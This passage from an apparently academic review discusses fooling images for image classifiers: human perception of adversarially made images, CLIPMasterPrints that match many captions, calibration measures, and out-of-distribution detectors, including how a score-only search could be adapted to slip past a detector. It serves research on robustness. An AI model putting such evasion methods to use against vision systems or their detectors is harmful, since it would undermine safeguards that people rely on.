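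Changes designed to fool the ordinary network had almost no effect on people's answers. When the changes came from an adversarially trained network, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. Someone clicking at random among the nine options would miss the original category 89% of the time, so the 90% figure alone doesn't show that participants saw something new.

A second experiment shows more clearly what people saw. The researchers changed each image towards a particular category, such as "dog", and measured how often people chose that category. They used an adversarially trained network and adjusted the results for random clicking by inattentive participants.

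| Starting image | People choosing the intended category |
|---|---|
| Photographs like those used in training | 60% |
| Other kinds of image of the same nine categories | 51% |
| Unrelated photographs from the internet and social media | 55% |
| Random noise | 70% |

Mixing in a photograph of the intended category, with the same limit on the total change, barely affected people's answers, so a visible trace of another animal is not enough to produce the effect. In follow-up tests of the first experiment, varying the exposure from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds made little difference. This makes it less likely that the images work only when people barely have time to look, although 0.8 seconds is still short.

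Gaziv and colleagues' result for random noise is the most relevant to fooling images. When they started from noise and followed the gradient of an adversarially trained network, people chose the intended label 70% of the time. Corrected for chance, that is 0.66, compared with 0.19 for Zhou and Firestone's static. Dujmović and colleagues had used the same approach with ordinary networks, and people matched those images to labels no better than chance. The experiments used different labels, tasks and display times, so we can't attribute the improvement to the network alone. But in Gaziv and colleagues' own experiment, changes made to photographs using an ordinary network had almost no effect on how people classified them, so adversarial training clearly matters.

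Noise also has an advantage as a starting image, because it doesn't already contain an animal that could obscure the new pattern. People also had to choose one of nine animals, so a vague outline could be enough. Gaziv and colleagues say the noise images were often unconvincing for some categories. They also found that images typically had to be changed about twice as much to shift people's answers as to shift those of a second, similarly trained network to the same extent.

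### Why resisting attacks isn't enough

People recognised metamers from adversarially trained networks more easily than those from standard networks. Training on random changes of the same size didn't have this effect, so the benefit seems to come from searching for damaging changes. But for every network that Feather and colleagues tested, people still recognised late-stage metamers less well than ordinary photographs.

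Networks that are harder to attack don't necessarily have more recognisable metamers. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness to attack and metamer recognisability was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also tested two modified versions of AlexNet. One reduced the distortions that appear when a network shrinks an image without smoothing it first. The other began with a stage inspired by the first visual area of the primate brain. The two versions resisted perturbed images about equally well, and both resisted fooling images better than the original AlexNet. Yet the first version's metamers were much more recognisable than the second's, mainly at intermediate stages.

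These results are possible because the two tests measure different things. A network resists perturbed images if it ignores small changes that people also ignore, and it does well on the metamer test if it responds to large changes that people consider important. Suppose a classifier labels a picture "bird" whenever it contains a large patch of red. Small alterations won't affect its answer, but it will also label a plain red square "bird". Adversarial training doesn't directly penalise that mistake, because it starts from photographs and changes them only slightly.

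The same distinction helps explain why a network that does better on unusual pictures may still accept images that people can't recognise. Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between how well people recognised a network's metamers and how accurately the network classified images such as silhouettes and line drawings. Networks trained on very large collections often do well on these images, but they can still give the same response to a photograph and to a pattern that people can't recognise.

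### Looking at several resolutions at once

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a different way to bring networks closer to human vision. People see objects from different distances, with varying blur and constant small eye movements, while a standard classifier receives one sharp image. The paper's classifier therefore receives several versions of each image, which for an image 32 pixels wide are 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels wide. The researchers add noise and small random changes in position, contrast and colour, then feed all four versions to the network together.

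This makes fine-grained static less effective. A pattern of alternating light and dark pixels mostly disappears when the picture shrinks to 4 pixels across, because neighbouring values average out. To affect all four versions, a pattern needs coarse structure as well as fine detail, and people are more likely to see shapes in coarse structure.

The classifier also combines predictions from several of its layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that when an attack makes the final layer label a picture of a dog as a car, earlier layers still mostly respond to the dog. Their method of combining predictions limits the influence of any one layer, so an attack has to change the predictions of several layers.

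They searched for images that this system labels with a given class and judged the results interpretable to people. They also report strong resistance to attack, but this needs careful independent testing, because random changes to the input can disrupt the calculations behind a standard attack without removing the weaknesses that another attack could find.

In a related experiment, the researchers left ordinary classifiers unchanged and searched for images by building each one as a sum of patterns at several resolutions, instead of adjusting every pixel independently. The researchers again found the images recognisable. So a standard network can give a high score to a picture that looks like its label as well as to one that looks like static. Getting recognisable pictures from a search is therefore weak evidence that the network has stopped accepting unrecognisable ones.

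### One image that matches many captions

Newer systems often learn from images paired with text instead of a fixed list of labels. One of the best known is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), from 2021. It turns an image and a caption into two lists of numbers, called vectors, and calculates how closely the vectors point in the same direction. This score, called cosine similarity, is at most 1. To search a collection of images, a person can type a caption and have CLIP rank the images by score.

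Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, made images that match many captions better than real pictures do. They scored each image against every target caption and changed the image to raise its lowest score. This prevents the search from producing an image that matches a few captions very well and the rest badly.

The images were made in three ways. The first method followed the gradient from a random image and produced something that people would not recognise. The second started from an existing picture and changed it within a limit, so it still looked fairly natural. The third used an evolutionary search and a separate image generator, and it needed only CLIP's scores, not its weights.

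In one test, the captions were "Random noise image" and the titles and artists of ten famous artworks, such as the *Mona Lisa* and *Guernica*.

| Image | Score with artwork captions | Score with "Random noise image" |
|---|---|---|
| Real artworks, each with its own title | 0.27–0.33 | 0.12–0.18 |
| Plain random noise | 0.12–0.18 | 0.28 |
| Gradient search from a random image | 0.54–0.55 | 0.24 |
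| Altered existing picture | 0.45–0.49 | 0.22 |
| Evolutionary search | 0.32–0.38 | 0.27 |

CLIP matched plain noise best with the caption for noise, a sensible answer that AlexNet couldn't give because none of its labels describes noise. But the unrecognisable image from the gradient search matched every artwork caption far better than the noise caption. Including a caption for noise therefore doesn't protect CLIP from an image designed to fool it.

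Freiberger and colleagues then made images to match 25 ImageNet classes at once. The image made using gradients scored higher than all but one of the 1,250 real validation photographs of those classes (99.92%). The image made by evolutionary search, without access to the weights, scored higher than 97.92% of them. On captions for the other 975 classes, which were not targets, the images scored higher than between 74% and 89% of the real photographs on average.

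With softmax, 25 tied labels would get at most 4% each, but CLIP scores each caption separately, so one image can come first in many different searches. Someone could add a few such images to a collection to push relevant pictures down the results.

The researchers suggest that the images work because of a gap between CLIP's representations of pictures and text. Even a real picture and a good caption usually score only about 0.3, so a synthetic image can score higher. When the researchers moved the two sets of representations closer together, the gradient-made image beat only 3.2% of the real photographs instead of 99.92%. This supports their explanation, but the fix was only partial, because a new image made to fool the adjusted system still beat 63.2%.

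The problem also affected two later systems trained on images and text, BLIP and SigLIP. These results measure the systems' scores but not what people see. Freiberger and colleagues judged for themselves that some of the pictures were unrecognisable, as the researchers had with the 2015 images.

### From matching captions to answering questions

A multimodal chat model accepts images and answers in free text. Its answer to a square of static could name an object, describe coloured noise or state that nothing is identifiable. The CLIP scores don't show which answer it would give. Many chat models use an image encoder trained in a similar way to CLIP's, but a language model then produces the answer, and further training can teach it to express doubt.

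There is some evidence that large vision-language models share weaknesses with other vision systems. Fort and Lakshminarayanan report that attacks built at several resolutions can transfer to these models. A successful attack shows that altering an image can change a model's answer, but not how often models name objects in noise.

The CLIP results also suggest that plain random noise would be too easy a test of a chat model. A useful test would include images made to fool the model's own encoder or a similar one, along with plain noise and ordinary photographs. The wording of the question would also matter, since "What object is this?" implies that there is an object, while "What do you see?" allows answers such as "static". To compare the model with people, researchers would need to ask both the same question and separately count named objects, descriptions of noise and refusals to guess.

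## How far can a classifier's confidence be trusted?

A network is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 99% of the labels it gives with 99% confidence should be correct. Calibration describes averages over many images, so a network can easily pass the usual test and still mislabel static with high confidence. AlexNet's 99% confidence that the robin square shows a robin therefore doesn't prove that the network is poorly calibrated.

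### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured calibration by sorting test images into bins according to confidence. In each bin they compared the average confidence with the share of correct labels. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of images in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\lvert \text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m \rvert$$

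Here *n* is the number of images, *n*ₘ is the number in bin *m*, accₘ is the share of images in that bin that the network labels correctly, and confₘ is its average confidence in its labels for them. Suppose 1,000 photographs fall into three bins.

| Photographs | Average confidence | Correct labels | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 97% | 450 (90%) | 7 points | 3.5 points |
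| 300 | 65% | 180 (60%) | 5 points | 1.5 points |
| 200 | 35% | 80 (40%) | 5 points | 1.0 point |

The ECE of 6% does not show that this network is overconfident in the first two bins and underconfident in the third. For classifiers with two labels, *V-ECE* (2026) splits the error into an overconfident and an underconfident part. The same split here would give 5 points of overconfidence and 1 point of underconfidence.

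A network can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help anyone pick out its mistakes. For example, a network that is right on 57% of photographs and reports 57% confidence for every one has an ECE of zero. Chat models that state their confidence in words have a similar problem. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compared the stated confidence of Qwen2-VL, a small model that accepts images, with a confidence signal taken from inside the model. On clean images, the two looked the same on a plot of confidence against accuracy. But the internal signal ranked a correct answer above a wrong one about 92% of the time, while the stated confidence did so 49% of the time, no better than chance.

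### Dividing the logits by a temperature

Guo and colleagues found that the networks of 2017 were overconfident on ordinary test photographs, and that larger networks tended to be more overconfident. Once a network labels nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce the training penalty further only by becoming more confident. In one training run on CIFAR-100, the share of wrong labels on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the penalty on those images rose, because the network's confidence percentages became less accurate.

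Their main remedy, temperature scaling, divides every logit by one number *T* before softmax. For the image with logits of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog, a temperature of 2 lowers the confidence in "chicken" from 69% to 52%, and a temperature of 0.5 raises it to 90%. The order of the labels never changes, so accuracy stays the same. Engineers choose *T* using photographs they kept out of training.

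*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) repeated such measurements on newer networks. The table combines some of its results with those of Guo and colleagues. The two studies used different bins, so small differences between their results mean little.

| Network | Test photographs | Year of measurement | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | CIFAR-100 | 2017 | 4.85% | 2.02% |
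| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-100 | 2017 | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 2017 | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| Vision Transformer | ImageNet | 2025 | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| ConvNeXt | ImageNet | 2025 | 9.4% | 1.6% |

ConvNeXt, the most recent design in the table, has a larger error than the older Vision Transformer. It was right on 86.2% of the photographs, but its confidence was too low, whereas the networks of 2017 were overconfident. BEiT and EVA, two other recent networks, were also underconfident. The common claim that neural networks are overconfident is therefore out of date for some networks on ordinary photographs, but these results don't show that those networks would have low confidence on static.

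### Why a good score on photographs says nothing about noise

Expected calibration error (ECE) is an average over a test set, and the ImageNet test set contains no fooling images. Two networks with identical outputs for every photograph in the set would have the same ECE, even if one labeled all static with 99% confidence and the other with 0.1%. Adding ten fooling images to 50,000 photographs could change the ECE by only about 0.02 percentage points.

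Temperature scaling has the same limitation. Guo and colleagues assume that the images used for choosing *T* and the images used for testing come from the same distribution as the training images. A temperature above 1 would lower AlexNet's confidence in the robin square somewhat. For example, if one label's logit is 15 higher than each of the other 999, a temperature of 1.5 lowers its confidence from 99.97% to 95.7%. But someone could still search for a new image using the scaled network. Reaching 99% confidence would then require a logit difference of about 17.3 instead of 11.5, which makes the search harder but doesn't rule it out.

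Even moderate differences between photographs and the training set affect calibration. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites an earlier comparison in which both accuracy and calibration got worse as test images moved away from the training data. Hekler and colleagues tested this with 19 kinds of damage, such as fog, blur and heavy compression, at five levels of severity. The older networks' calibration got worse, as expected. The newer networks had a lower ECE on damaged photographs because they had started out underconfident, and damage raises confidence relative to accuracy, which partly corrected this.

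Recalibrating EVA with a temperature chosen on clean photographs increased its ECE by 1.8 percentage points at the fourth level of damage and by 3.4 points at the fifth. Recalibration also increased ConvNeXt's error on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that many networks get wrong. When Hekler and colleagues retrained the networks to recognise skin lesions, the newer designs lost their unusual behaviour, and calibration error again rose with the number of mistakes. They infer that the robustness came from training on huge collections of similar photographs.

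According to *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Qwen2-VL's expected calibration error was between roughly 2% and 12% under most kinds of image damage. In one low-light setting, it jumped to 65% for the model's stated confidence and 61% for its internal signal, even though the internal signal was much better than the stated confidence at picking out errors on clean images.

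All these photographs, however dark or foggy, have a correct label on the network's list, but a fooling image doesn't. If every answer counts as wrong, accuracy on a set of fooling images is zero, and the expected calibration error (ECE) equals the network's average confidence, which is about 99% for the best-known examples. A perfectly calibrated network would need zero confidence on these images, which softmax can't produce because the top label's confidence is always at least 0.1% when there are 1,000 labels.

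### What would human confidence be?

The contrast between a confident classifier and a baffled person depends on which measure of people's responses is compared with the classifier's 99% confidence. Zhou and Firestone suggest applying softmax to people's votes, which gives near-certainty for raw vote counts but only about 15% for vote shares.

If the calculation uses vote counts, the result also depends on how many people vote. The table assumes, roughly as in Zhou and Firestone's static experiment, that one of eight images gets 29% of the votes and the other seven split the rest evenly. It allows fractions of a vote. They did not publish such a calculation.

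| People voting | Lead of the top image, in votes | Softmax share of the top image |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 48.5% |
| 20 | 3.8 | 86.1% |
| 50 | 9.4 | 99.9% |
| 167 | 31.5 | Over 99.999999% |

The percentage rises with the size of the group, even though individual voters are no surer. Softmax depends on the size of the gap in votes, which grows with the number of voters.

Using counts from 167 people instead of proportions is equivalent to choosing a temperature of 1/167. Training sets the scale of a network's logits, because the penalty pushes the shares towards the frequencies of the labels, and engineers can check the result on photographs with known answers. Nothing comparable sets the scale of votes, so the calculation is worthless as evidence of how sure people were. It does show that a modest preference and a near-certain percentage can be the same data in different units, which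 is a fair reason not to read too much into the machine's figure.

The plain vote share of 29% is a more natural summary, but it doesn't measure one person's confidence either. It could arise if everyone slightly favoured the same image, or if 29% of people were certain and the rest saw something else. Researchers can distinguish these cases by asking people how confident they are. Dujmović and colleagues did so in 2019, and the ratings were far below the networks' 99.6%. Golan and colleagues let people rate every label separately and give all of them zero, which comes closer to capturing what people see in static because they can say that no label fits.

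For ordinary images, such ratings can also serve as a target for the network. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) describes CIFAR-10S, a dataset in which each annotator divided their belief among the possible labels. Training on these individual ratings produced better calibration than training on a single agreed label. The same paper proposes adjusting a trained network so that its confidence in each label matches the share of people who chose it. By that standard, a network that labeled the static images with about 29% confidence would be doing well, though the target should come from people who were free to answer "none of these".

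### Training on fooling images

The obvious remedy is to train the network to recognize fooling images. Nguyen and colleagues evolved patterned images that fooled a network, added them to the training set as an extra class, trained a new network, and ran the search again.

On ImageNet, the median confidence for the evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. The extra class held 9,000 images, about seven times as many as an ordinary class, and the training did not prevent fooling without this imbalance. Nguyen and colleagues also showed the new network 70 images that people had bred on Picbreeder. It put 45 of them in the extra class, although it had never seen images like them and people could recognise what they showed. It had evidently learned to detect the output of a pattern-generating network, which is useful but different from learning that a picture shows no object. The researchers did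 not test the retrained network on static.

The remedy failed on MNIST. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the cycle until they had 15 networks, each trained on images that had fooled its predecessors. By the end, the extra class made up a quarter of the training set. Median confidence in new fooling images fell to 72.5% for the fourth network, but was 97.6% for the fifth and 99.2% for the fifteenth. They suspect that patterned images are easier to distinguish from photographs than from handwritten digits, which are also made of a few simple strokes. If so, the success on ImageNet depended a lot on the kind of image the search happened to produce.

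Using several networks gives limited protection. In a search for images that raised the average confidence of three networks, that average still had a median of 65.2% over all 1,000 labels and reached 100% for the best image. Two of the networks were closely related, and averaging lets a very high score from one network offset a low score from another. Reporting the lowest of the three scores would be stricter, but it should not be expected to be safe, because a search can raise the lowest score too, as Freiberger and colleagues did with captions.

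### Detecting unfamiliar images

Another approach leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a detector, used to judge whether its labels can be trusted. The detector computes a score for each image and rejects the image if the score falls below a threshold. It is meant to reject out-of-distribution images, which are of a kind absent from the training data. Engineers usually set the threshold so that 95% of familiar photographs pass.

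The simplest score is the softmax confidence itself, but it is unlikely to catch fooling images. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) reports that the usual threshold for two ImageNet networks was 38% confidence, which a square of static labelled with 99% confidence would easily pass. Raising the threshold to 99% would be impractical. AlexNet's median confidence on real photographs is 60.3%, so a 99% threshold would reject well over half of them.

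The energy score uses the logits before softmax removes their overall level:

$$S(x) = \log\left(e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}\right)$$

If one label has a logit of 15 and the other 999 have 0, the score is 15.0. If that label has a logit of −5 and the others have −20, the score is −5.0. The softmax confidence is 99.97% in both cases. The score can therefore reveal a poor fit that softmax confidence doesn't reflect, but only if unfamiliar images get low logits, which standard training doesn't ensure.

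*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors, including both of these, on 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in how they were trained. It measured how often each detector scored a familiar photograph above an unfamiliar image, where 50% is chance. The softmax threshold did this 90.7% of the time when the network had labelled the photograph correctly, but only 67.7% when it had not. So this detector partly measures how easy a photograph is to label. KNN, which compares the network's late-layer activity for an image with its activity for training photographs, reached 89.1% for correctly labelled photographs and 84.0% for mislabelled ones. GRAM, which uses statistics from early and late layers, reached 89.7% for both.

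No detector was best for every network. Many did well on the standard ResNet-50, on which their inventors had probably developed them, but worse on versions with more elaborate training. Detection improved with classifier accuracy among networks less accurate than the standard one, but declined very slightly with accuracy among the rest. The kind of unfamiliar image mattered most, accounting for about a third of the variation in the results.

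*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) shows how large that difference can be. Its detector uses CLIP to compare each image with texts chosen to describe things outside the known classes. The last column gives the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts as familiar when it accepts 95% of the familiar ones.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Unfamiliar images accepted |
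|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | NINCO (photographs of other things) | 60.9% |
| ImageNet | Textures (photographs of patterned surfaces) | 18.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 60.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 37.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | MNIST digits | 0.01% |

Handwritten digits are easy to tell from colour photographs, but photographs of things missing from the list of classes are hard to reject. The detector accepts 60.9% of those in NINCO. Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO by checking 5,879 images by hand, after finding ImageNet objects in many of the "unfamiliar" images that researchers had been using. About a quarter of a sample from Textures contained an ImageNet object, such as a zebra in an image of stripes. Some of the 18.2% of Textures images that the detector accepts may therefore be correct acceptances, but this can't explain the 60.9% for NINCO.

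Bitterwolf and colleagues tested detectors on simple synthetic images meant to imitate faults such as a broken camera. Surprisingly many detectors struggled with them, in particular some that did well on natural photographs. This is unexpected because static looks nothing like a photograph, so it might seem as easy to detect as digits. A detector's score on photographs is a poor guide to its score on noise, and calibration has a similar limitation.

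Training on outliers resembles the extra class of 2015. The network trains on its usual photographs and on a separate set of images that it should not assign to any class with confidence. In the large test set-up of *AOE* (2026), a recent method of this kind, the network must recognise 200 ImageNet classes, and photographs from the other 800 serve as outliers. The final test also uses photographs. This is sensible preparation for photographs of unknown animals and objects, but success on this test would not show that the network also rejects static.

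### Images made to pass the detector

The eight test collections that Krumpl and colleagues used include digits and simulated sensor faults, but no images optimised to pass a detector. Fooling images are made by optimisation, and the 2015 evolutionary algorithm could take a detector into account simply by discarding any mutated image that the detector rejects. The algorithm uses only scores, so it would work without access to the detector's internals. It would probably get past the detector, since the extra class in the MNIST experiment was a kind of detector and the search got past each new version.

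Model metamers matched to a photograph at a late stage often look like noise, yet their logits must be almost the same as the photograph's, so the softmax threshold and the energy score cannot reject the metamer without also rejecting the photograph. Neither can KNN if the match is at the layer it uses. GRAM has a better chance because it also uses early layers, where the two images can still differ. An attacker could try to match those layers as well, but people recognise metamers matched at early stages fairly easily, so the result might no longer look like noise.

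This gives some reason to prefer detectors that use the whole network, though the argument rests on how the methods work rather than on test results. A proper test would run the search against each detector and report how many images get past it, how long the search takes, and what people see in those images.

### Asking how likely the image is

A generative model estimates p(image), the probability of an image, so a system could use it to discount a confident label on a very improbable image. Nguyen and colleagues hoped this would work, and Golan and colleagues' results with digits offer some support.

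Hein and colleagues noted that some generative models give high probability to images from outside their training data. Even a good model can do this. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads. That sequence is about 10⁷⁰ times as probable as any particular sequence with 600 heads and 400 tails, yet nobody will ever see it, because there are so many mixed sequences. A detector that rejected only improbable sequences would accept 1,000 heads, even though that is the most suspicious result.

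Images may behave similarly. A very smooth or simple picture can be more probable under the model than any one detailed photograph, even if it looks like nothing the model would normally produce. Static should usually get a low probability, so the remedy seems more promising for static than for regular, patterned fooling images. A better detector would check whether the probability is typical for a photograph, and reject values that are too high as well as too low. But a search for fooling images can also steer p(image) into the accepted range.

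### What a user can infer from "99%"

Suppose a well-calibrated network labels 1,000 photographs with 99% confidence and gets 990 right. If ten images that show nothing on its list of labels also get 99%, the share of correct labels falls to 98%. With 100 such images it is 90%, and with 1,000 it is under 50%. The network's confidence is 99% in every case, so a user can't tell how often those labels are right without knowing what mix of images the network receives.

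A classifier's confidence is useful when the images resemble those used to measure its calibration. A person sorting holiday photographs, for example, can reasonably accept the 99% labels and check the 40% ones. Confidence is less reliable for photographs taken in fog or in the dark, and for objects that aren't among the classifier's labels. Even a recent detector designed to flag such objects may miss most of them.

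A classifier's past accuracy is no guide to how far its confidence can be trusted on an image that somebody chose for its score. Noise images that get high confidence are rare among the images a camera would record, but somebody searching for one needs to find only one. We can infer from AlexNet's 99% confidence on the robin square that it scored "robin" far above the other 999 labels, but not that the picture contains a robin or that another network or a person would choose the same label. The owner of a photo album can usually ignore this case, but the designer of a face-recognition lock can't, because the person at the door decides what to hold up to the camera.

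## Do the disagreements show that people and machines have different categories?

AlexNet labels a square of static a robin with over 99% confidence, and people who look at the square see no bird. It is tempting to infer that AlexNet and people don't have the same category of robin. Written out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. AlexNet is nearly certain that the square is a robin, which makes the square a clear member of its category.
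2. People do not see the square as a robin.
3. Systems that share a category agree on its clear members.

If all three are true, AlexNet and people don't share the category. Dujmović and colleagues nearly make this argument in the introduction to *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, where they take confident labels for such images as a sign that people and current networks classify images "in fundamentally different ways".

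### Is the square a clear robin to AlexNet?

Clear members of a category are typical of it, so a sparrow is a clearer example of a bird than a penguin is. Softmax scores don't measure typicality, since "robin" can score far above the other labels even when it fits the image badly. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) compares AlexNet to a person who has to label a fooling image from a short list. The person may be confident that "crossword puzzle" is the best label on the list without believing that the picture is a crossword puzzle.

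The critics defended the premise in their published replies to the reviewers of *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* They argued that when a network assigns one of 1,000 labels to fooling images with high confidence, this shows that it doesn't distinguish them from the other images in its test set. That doesn't follow, because two images with the same softmax probabilities can still produce very different activity inside the network.

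Late-stage model metamers, which reproduce a photograph's activity in a network's later layers, are better evidence for the premise than the robin square. If a photograph is a clear example of a bear by a measure based on those layers, so is its metamer, even when people see only noise in the metamer.

### Do people reject the label?

People chose AlexNet's labels more often than chance, but for most images this is compatible with the premise that they don't see the images as members of the class. Someone can choose "bagel" over "pinwheel" for a golden blob and still deny that the blob is a bagel. The premise is false only for images that people would accept as real examples, which may include the chain-link fence, and it is very probably true for static.

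The above-chance agreement suggests that people and AlexNet use some of the same features, but they could still draw the boundary of the category in different places.

Firestone warns that comparing only first answers can hide agreement. If two people look at Michelangelo's *David*, one might say "man" and the other "marble", though each would have given the other's answer second. He suggests asking people for ranked lists, like the ones networks produce. The 48-label data are a rough substitute because they rank labels by popularity across the group. AlexNet's label came ninth on average, so the fuller ranking shows some agreement that first answers miss, but the two sets of answers are still not similar.

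The premise also depends on which human responses count. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher Cameron Buckner, discusses "anthropofabulation", a bias in which researchers score nonhuman performance against an inflated picture of human competence. People who expect to see faces in noise often report them. Comparing AlexNet, which always has to name an object, with a calm observer who has unlimited time and no list of labels therefore favors the human.

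### Must systems that share a category agree?

The premise about agreement is the weakest of the three. Two systems with the same category may answer differently because they have different answers to choose from. Firestone imagines a person describing the "crossword puzzle" image as vertical bars on a swirling black and white background. AlexNet can't give that answer because it isn't in its list of labels.

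People and networks also differ in training and in input. Human vision is sharp and colourful at the centre of gaze but blurred and nearly colour-blind towards the edges, while a network may receive every part of an image in equal detail.

People also disagree with each other about what they see. A photograph of a dress became famous because some people saw it as black and blue and others as white and gold. Firestone points out that nobody concludes from this that the two groups have fundamentally different brains.

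Disagreement between networks is a stronger counterexample. AlexNet and GoogLeNet trained on the same photographs with the same labels, but agreed on only about a fifth of the patterned fooling images made for either one. If sharing a category required agreement on every image that one system labels with near-certainty, the two networks would share few categories. Someone could accept that result, but then the disagreements between people and machines would not show a difference specific to them.

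The reviewers of *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* asked what it means to categorise images in the same way, and whether all people, or all networks, do so. They wanted a clear criterion and evidence that networks differ less from one another than they do from people. The critics who wrote the paper accepted much of this. The published version concedes that if a fooling image fails to transfer to people, this does not by itself show that human vision and networks are fundamentally different.

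The reviewers also suggested that people and networks might categorise most images similarly, with fooling images as edge cases in which a network fails to detect that an image is meant to fool it. The critics disagreed because networks label these images with high confidence, countless such images exist for any label, and attacks work on many designs of network. These are good reasons to think that the failures are common among all possible images. But they could still be edge cases in practice, because this evidence doesn't show that the failures are common among the images a network normally receives.

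### When networks agree with each other but not with people

A more careful argument would compare how often networks agree with each other about an image with how often they agree with people. If the networks agree with each other far more often, they probably share something that people lack. The critics' ten-network experiment fits this pattern, since higher agreement among the networks made little difference to how often people agreed with the networks or with other people.

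This avoids the objection that networks disagree among themselves, but it doesn't explain why these ten agree, and all of them were trained on ImageNet. Suppose ten students learn the names of birds from the same faulty field guide. They will agree with one another and disagree with an ornithologist because of the book, not because their minds differ from the ornithologist's.

The reviewers suggested testing a second AlexNet trained on different photographs of the same classes. That would help answer this question, but the critics did not run the test. They cited a hypothesis from Goodfellow and colleagues that networks trained on different subsets of a training set learn roughly the same weights. Even if that is right, two subsets of ImageNet are much more alike than ImageNet and what a person sees in childhood. The critics did add to their paper that better training data might reduce the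 disagreement.

### Two senses of "category"

The word "category" can refer to a region of image space, meaning all the images that earn a certain label from a system. For a classifier, this region has an exact definition. If *z*ₖ(*x*) is the logit that the network gives label *k* for image *x*, the region for *k* is

$$R_k = \{\,x : z_k(x) > z_j(x) \text{ for every } j \ne k\,\}$$

"Category" can also mean knowledge of what makes something a robin. Someone with this knowledge knows that a robin is a living bird that hatched from a robin's egg, and that it would still be a robin if its feathers were dyed blue. They also know that a painted wooden decoy isn't a robin, even if they would label a photograph of it "robin".

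People can have the same categories and still label pictures differently, and they can also agree on labels without having the same categories. A short-sighted birdwatcher who loses her glasses will label many pictures differently, but she knows as much about robins as before. Someone who had memorised thousands of photographs might label pictures as well as she does while knowing nothing about eggs or feathers.

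The experiments with fooling images reach the region. They present pictures and record labels, and they show that AlexNet's region for "robin" includes static that people would leave out of theirs. In this sense the categories differ, but so do the categories of any two networks that disagree about a single image. It is more useful to ask how much they differ, and the answer depends on which images one counts. If *h*(*x*) is a person's label for an image, *m*(*x*) is the machine's label and *D* is the source of the test images, their agreement is

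$$A(D) = \Pr_{x \sim D}\,[\,h(x) = m(x)\,]$$

The rate of agreement depends on which images *D* includes, and no choice of *D* is neutral. On ImageNet test photographs, the copy of AlexNet that Nguyen and colleagues used matched the human-approved label 57.4% of the time. In the 48-label task, people matched AlexNet on about 10% of the patterned fooling images, even though they had far fewer labels to choose from. If *D* included every possible image equally, almost all of them would be static. People who could answer freely would call them static, while AlexNet would name an object, so agreement would be close to zero.

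Fooling images are much weaker evidence about knowledge. AlexNet's training only required it to match photographs with labels, so there was little reason, even before fooling images, to think it had learned that robins hatch from eggs. A network that rejected all static could still lack any knowledge of birds. Experiments can provide some evidence of what a system has learned about how a robin looks, but they have to change one property of an image at a time and record whether the label changes.

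### Firestone on performance and competence

Firestone mainly argues that a system's behaviour can be a poor guide to what it knows. He borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence, a system's underlying knowledge, and performance, how it behaves when it uses that knowledge. For example, an English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim".

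Psychologists rely on this distinction when they study infants. Babies may drop their favourite toys because they control their hands poorly, rather than because they know nothing about gravity. When they watch puppet shows, which don't require them to move, they reveal some knowledge of gravity by looking longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface.

A fair test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak, but that may be because their vocal tracts can't make the sounds. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never its grammar, which made it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

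Firestone proposes three ways to make tests of people and machines similarly fair:

- **Give machines human limits.** Elsayed and colleagues did this when they put a model of the retina in front of their networks.
- **Give people machine limits.** Zhou and Firestone's forced choices did this.
- **Fit the task to each system.** People can recognise an airplane from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy collapses if the patch shrinks slightly more. Networks' accuracy on the same patches declined gradually, which looked like a basic difference in how they recognise things. But researchers had found those patches by testing people. When others found patches by testing a network, its accuracy collapsed sharply as well.

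Firestone's standard sometimes counts against the machines. In one set of experiments from 2018, nine convolutional networks learned to judge whether two simple shapes touched, or whether one enclosed the other, but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not reliably above chance after a million. Poor human eyesight can't explain this gap, because people did better, and both sides chose between the same two answers. Firestone therefore accepts it as a deep difference between people and those networks. The finding concerns particular designs and doesn't settle what later networks can do.

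Fooling images haven't been checked as thoroughly. Making people choose from AlexNet's labels raised agreement above chance but left most of the disagreement, so differences in the available answers can't fully explain it. The limits of eyesight remain a possible cause of the disagreement over static. No experiment has given people and networks similar training.

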